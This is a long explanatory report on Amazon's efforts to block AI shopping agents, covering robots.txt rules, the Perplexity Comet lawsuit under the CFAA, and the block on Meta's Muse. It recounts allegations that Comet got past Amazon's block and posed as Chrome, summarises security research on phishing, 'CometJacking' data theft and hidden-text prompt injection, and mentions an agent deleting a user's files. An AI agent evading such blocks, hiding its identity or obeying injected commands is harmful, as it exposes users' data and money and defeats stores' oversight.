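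GoogleAgent-Shopping is the only entry named in reports that is plainly about shopping. The July 2025 rules also covered Project Mariner, Google's experimental agent for using websites, which could shop but was built for other tasks too. ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot handle questions of every kind, many of them about products. Modern Retail cites a working paper by OpenAI's economists that puts shopping-related queries at about 50 million a day.

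ClaudeBot is a training crawler, so its entry is little evidence of how Amazon would treat a shopping agent from Anthropic. Amazon works with Anthropic elsewhere. On 23 September 2026, a day after the date of Manic's copy, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced a test version of a plugin that brings sellers' Amazon data into Claude. The plugin is for merchants managing their own stock and prices, and it doesn't let Claude shop for customers. Amazon evidently objects to particular uses of its site and has no general ban on Anthropic.

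### What a rule does, and which agents it misses

The rule against Google's shopping agent takes two lines:

```
User-agent: GoogleAgent-Shopping
Disallow: /
```

A compliant bot downloads robots.txt before it requests any other page. It follows the group of rules under its own name or, if there isn't one, the general group, marked with an asterisk. It then compares the address it is about to request with the path after "Disallow". Here that path is a single slash, which begins every address on the site, so the bot leaves without opening a product page. It also has to check the file again from time to time. Amazon says its own product-listing bot, AmazonProductDiscoverybot, does so every hour.

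EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that OpenAI's bots can ignore robots.txt rules. TechRadar was therefore too quick to conclude that ChatGPT could no longer read Amazon's prices and reviews.

An agent that shops through an ordinary browser may never read Amazon's robots.txt rules. Chrome, for example, loads a product page without checking robots.txt first, and an agent operating Chrome does the same unless its developer has added a check.

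A site may also have no bot name to put on the first line of a robots.txt rule. Amazon's product bots send what looks like a standard Firefox or Chrome user agent string, with the bot's name in brackets at the end. Without that name, the string would look like an ordinary customer's. Muse posed this problem because it drives a normal Chromium browser and Meta had published no name for it that a rule could use.

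Even when a company publishes its bots' names, a rule has to use the right one. A rule for GoogleAgent-Shopping, for example, doesn't cover Google-Agent, another bot Google describes. Amazon therefore has to find out about each new bot and add it, which helps explain why the list is so long. It could instead use the asterisk to ban every visitor the file doesn't name, but that would also turn away any search engine without its own entry, and browsers would still ignore the rule.

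The labelling rule in Amazon's Conditions partly makes up for this weakness, because an agent that complies gives Amazon a name to add to robots.txt.

### Had Amazon already blocked OpenAI's and Google's agents?

Amazon's robots.txt file had rules against Google's agents by July 2025 and against OpenAI's ChatGPT-User by that November. In September 2026, TechSpot published an article saying Amazon was "actively working to block" Google's and OpenAI's agents. Its headline said Amazon planned to block them, which is wrong about robots.txt, where GoogleAgent-Shopping was still listed three days before the article appeared.

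However, those rules don't show that Amazon was also blocking agents at its servers. The main evidence for that is complaints from users. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a report by The Verge with links to posts about three agents that couldn't use Amazon: Grok Bot, OpenAI's personal agents (Dots), and an agent from the start-up Instinct. The times of the posts are calculated from their post numbers, as for Musk's posts. The post about Instinct's agent is from 2 October. The posts about Grok Bot and Dots are from 15 October, at 03:21 and 17:50 UTC respectively.

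Amazon may therefore have started refusing Dots only after TechSpot's article, although there may be earlier complaints than the one The Verge found. If so, "plans" might have been right about OpenAI in the narrow sense that the refusals came later, but TechSpot cites no announcement of such a plan. There don't seem to be similar complaints about Google's agents, so the evidence that Amazon has blocked them is still its robots.txt file.

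The Grok Bot post appeared on 15 October, more than two and a half hours before Musk promised to cover the bot's mistakes. If The Verge describes the post accurately, Amazon was already refusing the bot before Musk made that promise, so the promise can't have provoked the block.

### Whether Dots can buy on Amazon

Dots probably couldn't buy on Amazon in early December 2026. IT之家 reported on 18 November that users of Dots and Instinct had trouble when their agents tried to shop there. Amazon said it applied the same policies to all outside agents. Jassy said the company was in talks with all the firms involved, but neither Amazon nor OpenAI appears to have announced a deal since.

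OpenAI has meanwhile made it easier for Dots to pay. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a wallet launched on 13 November that charges the customer's card through a substitute token, so the card number stays hidden. The customer checks the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This addresses some of the concern about card details, but stores can still refuse the agent. On the same day, OpenAI published a guide for businesses, and one of the guide's stated aims is to secure access for agents.

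On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. More people can now ask a Dot to buy something on Amazon, but this doesn't change Amazon's rules. The cheaper plan may not include the wallet, which launched only for US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan.

### Whether any entry names Grok Bot

No published account of Amazon's robots.txt mentions an entry for Grok Bot. This is weak evidence that no entry exists, because the accounts name only a handful of the 101 groups in the September file, and Amazon could have added one later. Anyone can open the file and search for "Grok", but a match might refer to a crawler that collects training data for the chatbot rather than the shopping agent.

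Listing Grok Bot in robots.txt probably wouldn't have made much difference to the customers who complained in October. It is unclear whether the agent's remote browser reads the file, and the Conditions of Use cited in the warning apply to an agent whether or not the file lists it.

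## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A trial judge found in March 2026 that Amazon would probably win. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and found that Amazon would probably lose. Amazon blocked Muse in September and Grok Bot in October, after the appeals court's ruling.

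### Amazon's requests to stop

The dispute is older than Comet. On 31 October 2025, Moez Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, sent Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, a letter titled *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In it, he traced the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity offered a feature called Buy with Pro, which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran itself, some with Prime memberships. Customers could have trouble returning goods because the orders belonged to Perplexity's accounts. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop placing orders this way and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

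Comet came out in 2025 and used the customer's own account instead. In early August, Amazon noticed the assistant operating in its store and told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to identify themselves. Kaba wrote that Perplexity refused and that Amazon then restricted the assistant's access. He alleged that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the restriction within 24 hours. Amazon complained again in September. The October letter gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday 3 November to comply.

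Judge Milan Smith's later opinion for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) supports part of this account. Smith wrote that Amazon had refused permission both before and after Comet's release. He also noted that the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself after Amazon blocked it.

Amazon sued in the federal court for Northern California the day after the deadline. It was the company's first legal action against an AI company over autonomous shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon asked for damages, a permanent end to the conduct, and a preliminary injunction, which is a court order that binds a party while a lawsuit is being decided.

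### Amazon's arguments and the evidence for them

Amazon's complaint opens by accusing Perplexity of choosing to "disguise" an automated browser as a human user, in a passage quoted in *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), a post on the AI-lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Amazon says that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity did choose not to label the assistant's requests as coming from an agent, and Smith described that choice as central to the dispute. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity also set out to evade Amazon's block.

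Amazon presented its demand as a call for openness, but Smith noted that labeling the assistant would also have let Amazon block it. Perplexity therefore had a commercial reason to refuse. Amazon was more direct in a public statement that November. It compared Comet to travel agencies that book airline tickets and said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether, as PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents* reported.

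Amazon also alleged that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). But Kaba's letter describes how Amazon identified the assistant in August 2025. Both could be true if the later version of Comet was harder to detect.

On security, Kaba pointed first to Perplexity's own terms. He wrote that they gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping the data safe. He then cited two press reports about attacks on Comet:

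- In August 2025, Tom's Hardware covered security audits by Brave, which makes a rival browser, and the security company Guardio. Comet read an obvious phishing email, opened the fraudulent site and asked its user for their bank login, without any warning.
- In October, The Hacker News described "CometJacking", in which one click could turn the assistant into a tool for stealing data. The attack got round Perplexity's protections by re-encoding the data, so that the software no longer recognised it as sensitive.

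Brave published further findings that October, which Kaba's letter doesn't cite. Its researchers hid instructions in an image, in text too faint for a person to notice. When a user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, the software could extract the hidden words and treat them as commands, a form of prompt injection. Brave showed that the attack was possible, but didn't show that anyone had used it to rob an Amazon customer.

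Amazon's remaining argument was that Comet made shopping worse. Kaba wrote that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that customers might miss important product information. His most concrete example was that Comet didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way, which can save time and packages. These are real drawbacks. Customers can notice a slow delivery and stop using the assistant, but they are much less able to judge whether it is secure.

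### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity argued publicly that its assistant acts in the user's place. In a blog post on the day of the lawsuit, it accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor" or to have an assistant act for them, according to the trade publication CX Dive. It also called Amazon's legal threat bullying. After a later ruling, a Perplexity spokesperson told reporters that users have the right to choose their own AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

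In court, Perplexity described the assistant differently, as "mere computer software" with no intent of its own. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at Amazon's checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a hired assistant is a person whom a shop can turn away, while a browser is a tool the customer uses. Perplexity needed the second description for its legal case because the CFAA applies to people and companies, not to software.

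Perplexity also argued that Amazon was protecting its advertising. Its blog post accused Amazon of putting ads, sponsored results and upselling ahead of a quick purchase, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity's opening brief on appeal added that Amazon wanted to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools.

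This is plausible, since Amazon earns money from ads that an agent can skip and competes with Perplexity through its own shopping AI. But Amazon may also have a genuine security concern. Its motive also has little bearing on the CFAA, under which courts consider who accessed a computer and whether they were allowed to. Smith's opinion doesn't address the advertising argument.

### The question under the CFAA

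Under the part of the CFAA that the courts considered, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had,
- obtained information as a result,
- obtained it from a "protected computer", a category that includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

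The companies argued mostly about the first two requirements, and whether those were met depends on how Comet works. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. When a customer who is signed in to Amazon asks the assistant to buy, for example, a water-jug filter, Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on the customer's computer follows them, for instance by clicking on a filter, which requests another page. This repeats until the assistant has placed the order.

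Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the customer's computer, while Perplexity's servers direct much of what that computer does. The customer has accessed Amazon if access means making the connection, but Perplexity has also taken part if access includes deciding what to request and click.

Authorization is a separate problem, because Amazon has refused the agent access even though the customer has allowed it. The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' agreement, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook. It continued after Facebook blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Under that precedent, a user's permission isn't enough once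 the site has clearly refused access.

Kaba cited the case in his letter. Amazon's account of its dispute with SpaceX closely followed the same pattern: a refusal, a technical block, an alleged workaround and then a formal demand to stop.

### The injunction of March 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney heard the motion in San Francisco in March 2026. She tentatively ruled for Amazon, indicating that it was a close call, then granted the injunction on 9 March in a short written order. Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity, through Comet, accessed customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She also found that Perplexity sent private account information to its own servers. Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and Perplexity hardly disputed that this had cost more than $5,000.

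According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* and distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization. By her reasoning, Perplexity lost any right of access when Amazon withdrew permission, whatever the customer wanted.

This answered the question about authorization much better than the one about access. In the passage that Smith later quoted, Chesney wrote that Perplexity accesses the accounts "through its Comet browser", which assumes that Perplexity, and not its user, does the accessing. *Power Ventures* was little help on this point because the appeals court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Kieran McCarthy, a guest writer on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, recalled having described Chesney's decision as "a shockingly poor effort"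 to apply the law to AI agents. That is harsh, since Chesney herself had called the case close, but McCarthy was right about where the order was weak.

The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026) reported that Amazon later called the injunction narrow because it concerned the password-protected parts of the site. A shopping agent needs access to those parts to place an order from a customer's account.

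According to Ballard Spahr, the injunction never took effect, so no court order has kept Comet off Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported on 10 March that Perplexity had to stop for now, but Chesney had suspended the injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a longer pause. Perplexity appealed that same day. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before the seven days ran out and later extended the hold until it had decided the appeal.

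### The appeal

In its April brief, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Its lawyers argued that Safari only displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers direct an assistant that acts on its own. Perplexity cited Meta's lawsuit against BrandTotal, whose browser extension copied what Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The court in that case didn't count the copying as access to Facebook's computers.

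Three judges heard the case in Seattle on 11 June. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by the investment site Stockopedia. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one of the judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under such an old law.

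The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Smith found that neither side's main precedent fitted the case, because *Power Ventures* had never analysed access and Comet's assistant did more than BrandTotal's extension, which only collected data passively.

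Smith then turned to the text of the law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word covers people and organisations. Smith concluded that the assistant is a tool, however advanced, and so can't be the one that accesses Amazon. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and its allies explained in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and Smith relied on that account. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry, so Smith held that on these facts the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help.

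The last step is the least certain, because calling the assistant a tool rules out the software but doesn't settle whether the customer, Perplexity or both were using it. Tung's comparison with a key shows how one could reach the other answer. Smith supported his conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, though companies can also sue under it. Smith pointed out that on Amazon's reading, customers might be guilty of conspiring in Perplexity's access or aiding it. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalise asking a browser for help with shopping.

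The court reached the same conclusion on California's computer-access law, but in much less detail. That law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity sends the instructions that lead to each click, so arguing that the company causes access is easier than arguing that it enters Amazon's computers itself. Smith answered that the law still concerns the person responsible, and that the user was that person.

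The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough after the store has refused. Because Amazon was unlikely to prove access, Smith did not need to rule on authorization or the other requirements. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law on that point. If Amazon could show that an agent's maker had itself accessed the store, the customer's consent might well fail as a defence.

### How the appeals court weighed the harm

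To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it is likely to win. The court also considers whether the company will suffer harm that money can't repair, how an order would affect each side, and what serves the public. Chesney's brief finding on harm was that Perplexity would keep doing what it was doing. That might have been enough if Amazon had shown a likely CFAA violation, because courts have treated unauthorized access as irreparable harm. Without a likely violation, Amazon needed evidence of actual damage, but it had produced little.

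Smith called Amazon's evidence of lost customers or goodwill weak. In his view, the complaint that the assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option was abstract, and customers who had chosen to use Comet might blame Comet for a bad purchase. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert had been unable to reproduce the risks in full and that the company had since dealt with them. Smith accepted that the assistant might bring some security risk to Amazon, but not enough to favour an injunction, and he made no finding that Comet was safe.

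In its discussion of the public interest, on pages 20 and 21 of the opinion, the court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". News reports have quoted these words, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) correctly attributes them to Smith. He was describing an injunction against conduct that probably broke neither law. He didn't say that customers have a right to use any agent they like in any store, and the sentence wouldn't help Perplexity much if Amazon had a sound claim of another kind.

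Digital-rights groups welcomed the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called it a commonsense technical reading of the law. Its approval is unsurprising, since the court relied on a description of Comet that EFF had supplied.

### Whether the ruling would protect Grok Bot

Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court. He wrote that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents, and he left open whether Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that would amount to entering Amazon's servers.

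Those limits matter for Grok Bot because its browser normally runs on a virtual machine in Cursor's cloud, whereas Comet runs on the customer's computer. The fact that most helped Perplexity, that the customer's own computer requested Amazon's pages, is therefore usually missing. Amazon could argue that SpaceX or Cursor accesses its servers directly, and could then use *Power Ventures* to argue that its refusal outweighs the customer's permission.

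SpaceX could answer that each user directs a dedicated machine, like someone who rents a remote desktop, so the user is still the one who accesses Amazon. The rule of lenity would still apply. No court seems to have decided between these positions, and Amazon doesn't appear to have made a CFAA claim against SpaceX.

The CFAA concerns entry into computers, so where the browser runs could decide such a case, even though the customer might never notice it. That would be an odd result, because the same customer asking for the same filter would be protected with one agent and not with the other.

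### What Amazon can still do

Amazon can still use technical measures to block agents. The appeals court refused to bar Perplexity from Amazon's store, but it didn't require Amazon to give the company access. Blocking works less well against software like Comet, which runs on the customer's computer. If Kaba's account is right, Amazon's first block on Comet lasted less than a day.

Amazon can also keep using its contract with customers to tell them which agents they may use. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the decision does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". The footnote does not endorse those terms, and the court did not interpret the section on agents in the Conditions of Use or decide whether a customer who uses Comet breaks it.

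The court also didn't decide whether the Conditions bind Perplexity. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Customers accept the Conditions when they use the store, but Perplexity may not have accepted them for purchases customers make through its browser. Amazon wrote the section to cover anyone who enables an agent's use, but it can't bind people to a contract just by naming them in it. The accounts that Perplexity ran for Buy with Pro might help Amazon if Perplexity accepted the Conditions when it opened them. Amazon could also claim that Perplexity leads customers to break their own agreements. Smith left such claims open, writing that the court wasn't deciding Perplexity's liability in other contexts, "including tort claims".

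Contract law is less powerful than the CFAA in some ways. Breaking a shop's terms isn't normally a crime, and Amazon would have to prove what the breach cost it. Suing its own customers would also be unattractive. But Amazon wouldn't need to show that anyone had accessed its computers, which was the only element of the CFAA claim that the appeals court decided against it.

Amazon's original claims have also survived, at least formally, because the court cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney without dismissing any of them. It held only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the existing evidence. Amazon could try again with better evidence of how much Perplexity controls the assistant. Amazon had also sued under a fraud provision of the CFAA, which neither court discussed. That provision requires access too, so Amazon would still have to prove it.

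### The case since August

On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, according to FindLaw. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" and argued that the three judges had been wrong to lift the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court denied the request on 10 September.

Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, the direction Smith's footnote pointed to. According to Constantin, Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted". "Its" could refer to either company. The accusation probably concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, since the appeals court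 relied heavily on the statement that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

If Amazon can prove that this statement was false, it may revive the CFAA claim, because Smith expressly left room for a different result on new facts. For now, the alleged falsehood is only an accusation in a complaint. It is also possible that the statement was true when it was made and that Comet has changed since the companies submitted their evidence.

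In early December 2026 the case was back before the trial court, with no trial yet and no reported ruling on the new complaint. The usual 90 days for asking the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, counted from the refusal of a rehearing, were due to end on 9 December.

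## Amazon's block on Meta's Muse, September 2026

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. By the night of Sunday 20 September, Amazon was blocking it from shopping. Amazon gave three reasons: Meta hadn't told Amazon that the agent would use its store, Muse didn't identify itself, and it appeared to collect and keep customers' credentials. Amazon has given no public reason for blocking Grok Bot.

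### From launch to block in twelve days

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), presents it as an agent for everyone. It needs no technical experience, most of what people need is free, and they can give it jobs through WhatsApp. Although Muse was at first available only in the United States, it could have brought Amazon far more automated shoppers than Grok Bot, which launched only for subscribers to expensive plans.

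Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who had spotted several of Amazon's robots.txt changes, published a breakdown of Muse's code about three hours after the announcement. According to PPC Land, he found that Muse could check out in three ways. It can use Stripe's Link wallet on sites that already use Stripe, or an interface built for software at Shopify stores. Otherwise, it operates a browser and types card details into the store's checkout form. He wrote that "most website operators will just outright block" agents that browse websites, and Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks.

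Amazon first asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse entirely, according to GeekWire's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Meta declined. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to "requests", so Amazon may have asked more than once. The dates aren't public, but if Amazon learned of Muse only at its launch, as its complaint about notice implies, the requests, the refusal and the block all fell within 12 days. Amazon sued Perplexity about three months after noticing Comet in its store. It doesn't appear to have sued Meta.

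The Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity depended on Comet running on the customer's own computer. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Amazon could at least have tried a CFAA claim against Meta. Manic therefore goes too far when it says that "the CFAA was gone" after the ruling and gives this as one reason Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use. A warning based on those terms was quicker than a CFAA claim and didn't need a judge.

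### What the warning stopped

People who tried to shop on Amazon with Muse saw a popup. *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the wording GeekWire reported: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The sentence ended by reminding customers that they had agreed to those conditions.

It is unclear whether Muse could still look at products. In the passage Gruber quotes, Amazon cut the agent off from "shopping" on customers' behalf, which might mean only buying. In *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, Kitson (2026) writes that Amazon denied customers access to the web store itself when they used Muse. The popup fits Kitson's version better, since its objection is to "access" and it doesn't mention orders. Amazon's Conditions also bar an agent from the whole store once Amazon has asked it to stay away. But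 Amazon could enforce that rule only at login or checkout, and the reports don't make clear how far Muse got before the popup appeared.

In its summary of the Perplexity case, Cooley says Amazon's terms limit agents to the public parts of the site. On that reading, even a properly labelled agent could compare prices but not sign in to buy something from a customer's account. This limit isn't among the four technical requirements in the Conditions' section on agents, so Cooley may have taken it from Amazon's court filings.

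Muse's users could still buy from Amazon themselves. According to Kaziukėnas, they can turn down all three of Muse's payment methods and finish a purchase on a store's own website. Amazon also doesn't appear to have closed any accounts over Muse. By contrast, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

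### The complaint about notice

Amazon objected that Meta never told it Muse would enter its store. Meta doesn't seem to have disputed this. In its launch post, Meta doesn't mention Amazon and promises that people can use Link's single-use cards to buy things "safely across the internet", which seems to imply that stores don't have to agree.

The complaint is probably accurate, but it is the weakest of the three. Amazon's Conditions don't require an agent's maker to register or ask first, and nobody expects the maker of a web browser to warn shops before releasing it.

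Meta had an easy opportunity to raise the subject with Amazon. According to PPC Land, on 24 April 2026 both companies joined the technical council of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard Google introduced for purchases by AI agents. Meta is unlikely to have used council meetings to tell a competitor about an unreleased product, but it could have contacted Amazon on launch day.

Notice mattered much less after Amazon found Muse and asked Meta to withdraw it, because Meta then knew what Amazon wanted and refused. The Conditions directly cover that situation, but whether they bind Meta, which isn't the customer, is as unsettled as it is for Perplexity.

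### The complaint about identification

Amazon's second objection has a firmer basis in its rules, which require agents to put their names in the user agent string of every request. Meta's launch post doesn't explain how Muse identifies itself to websites, and Meta doesn't seem to have answered this complaint.

The outside evidence mostly favours Amazon. Meta had published no name for Muse that a robots.txt rule could use, and Kaziukėnas's account of the browser mode describes software that fills in a store's form much as a person would. PPC Land goes further and calls the mode "designed to be indistinguishable from a person at a form", but the findings it reports don't quite show that. Stores build their forms for people, so any software that uses one has to act somewhat like a person, and it could do so while still accurately identifying itself. Kaziukėnas also examined the app's code,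 which may not reveal what the browser sends to Amazon, because that browser runs in Meta's cloud.

Anyone with Muse could test Amazon's claim by sending the agent to a website that shows visitors their own user agent string. Amazon would be right if the string looked like an ordinary copy of Chrome, but would need to explain its claim if the string contained "Agent/Muse". None of the coverage mentions such a test.

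Amazon blocked Muse, so it could evidently recognise the agent without a label, but a missing label still causes trouble for stores. Brent W Peterson, who writes about shopping agents, commented under Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". A store that has to guess will sometimes turn away a real customer, as Amazon did in August when its defences against scrapers hid reviews from shoppers.

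Meta had the same reason as Perplexity not to label Muse for Amazon's benefit. It might have gained more by labelling Muse at other stores, where an accurate label could help the agent pass a fraud check.

### The complaint about credentials

In GeekWire's paraphrase, which Gruber quotes, Amazon's third objection was that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials" and that this could create privacy and security risks. TechSpot left out "appears" and reported that Amazon said Muse captures credentials.

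On launch day, Meta had described how Muse handles credentials, so its account isn't a reply to Amazon, though it addresses the same issues. When a user gives Muse a password, it goes into secure storage on that user's virtual machine. Muse can use the password without seeing it, and Meta says the same is true of passwords that users type into Muse's browser themselves. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse also checks with the user before making a purchase and keeps a full record of its actions.

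TechSpot thought that Amazon's statements partly contradicted these assurances, but the two accounts are compatible. Amazon complained that Muse captures and stores credentials, and Meta openly says that it stores them. Meta's assurance is that the AI can't read them. This keeps prompt injection from making the model reveal a password, since the model never receives it, but it doesn't help if a thief breaks into the storage.

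Meta said it would introduce a Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta could technically access the data on the version it released in September.

Once Muse has signed in, it can place orders without reading the password, so a deceptive product listing might lead it to buy the wrong thing even if nobody steals the password. Meta relies on Sentinel and the approval step to prevent this. Axios gives an example of how a different agent with broad access, OpenClaw, went wrong. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, said it deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, though nobody had stolen her credentials.

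There is little independent evidence about how safely Muse stores passwords. The findings PPC Land reports from Kaziukėnas's inspection concern shopping and payment, and an app's code can't show what happens on Meta's servers. Amazon doesn't seem to have published a case in which Muse exposed a customer's account. It had more evidence against Comet, since its lawyer's letter cited tests in which researchers fooled that browser. An outside audit of Meta's storage would be more informative than either company's description.

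### Amazon's principle and its comparisons

An Amazon spokesman told Forbes, in a statement quoted by TechSpot, that outside apps which buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon had published nearly identical wording about Comet in November 2025, so it didn't invent the principle for Meta. It used similar language in the Perplexity case in March, when spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told The Verge that the injunction would prevent "unauthorized access to the Amazon store", according to *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent court order*.

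Meta could meet the demand to operate openly by labelling Muse. The demand to respect Amazon's decision is much larger, because it lets Amazon veto an agent however well the agent behaves. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, which went further than asking it to fix the label or the password storage. Amazon would probably have kept Muse out even if Meta had dealt with all three complaints.

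In the 2025 statement, Amazon defended the principle as normal practice elsewhere, citing food delivery apps and restaurants, delivery services and the stores they shop from, and online travel agencies and airlines. These comparisons are only partly convincing.

In 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro bought things through its own Amazon accounts, much as a food delivery app stands between the restaurant and the diner. A restaurant has good reason to want a say over an app that takes the order and the payment, because the restaurant may get the blame if dinner arrives cold, even though it didn't handle the delivery. Muse doesn't stand between Amazon and the customer in this way if it signs in with the customer's own login. The order then goes into the customer's account, and Amazon still knows who bought the item and where to send it.

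The travel comparison is stronger on accuracy. Fares change quickly, and airlines don't want agencies to advertise fares that are no longer available. Jassy has similarly complained that shopping agents get prices and delivery times wrong. But an agent in Amazon's own checkout sees the current price before it pays. An agency also often handles changes and refunds for the tickets it sold, whereas a Muse user who wants to return something would still deal with Amazon.

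Those industries also didn't settle on consent as smoothly as Amazon's statement implies. Some delivery apps took orders for restaurants that had never agreed to it, and California didn't require an agreement until 2021. That year, Southwest Airlines sued the booking site Kiwi.com for selling its tickets without permission. These disputes support Amazon's claim that businesses want a veto, but some businesses needed a new law or a lawsuit to get one.

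Gruber instead compares Muse to a human assistant hired to buy things on Amazon. Amazon wouldn't stop the human assistant, he writes, and seemingly couldn't, so he asks why an AI assistant should be different. He suggests that Amazon isn't going to let Meta's software crawl its store and aggregate purchasing data. Meta might learn the shopping habits of millions of households, whereas a human assistant learns those of one. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems, but users have to opt out if they don't want Meta to train its AI models on their interactions.

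Meta is also in a weak position to reject the principle. Gruber suspects that Meta stops other companies' agents from acting as clients for Instagram or Facebook. He offers no evidence, but *Facebook v. Power Ventures* is a good precedent, because Meta, then called Facebook, wanted much the same from Power Ventures as Amazon wanted from Meta.

### The Muse and Grok Bot blocks compared

Far more is public about the Muse block, mainly because Amazon talked to reporters about it.

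| | Muse | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8 September 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Earliest known report of the block | 20 September | 15 October |
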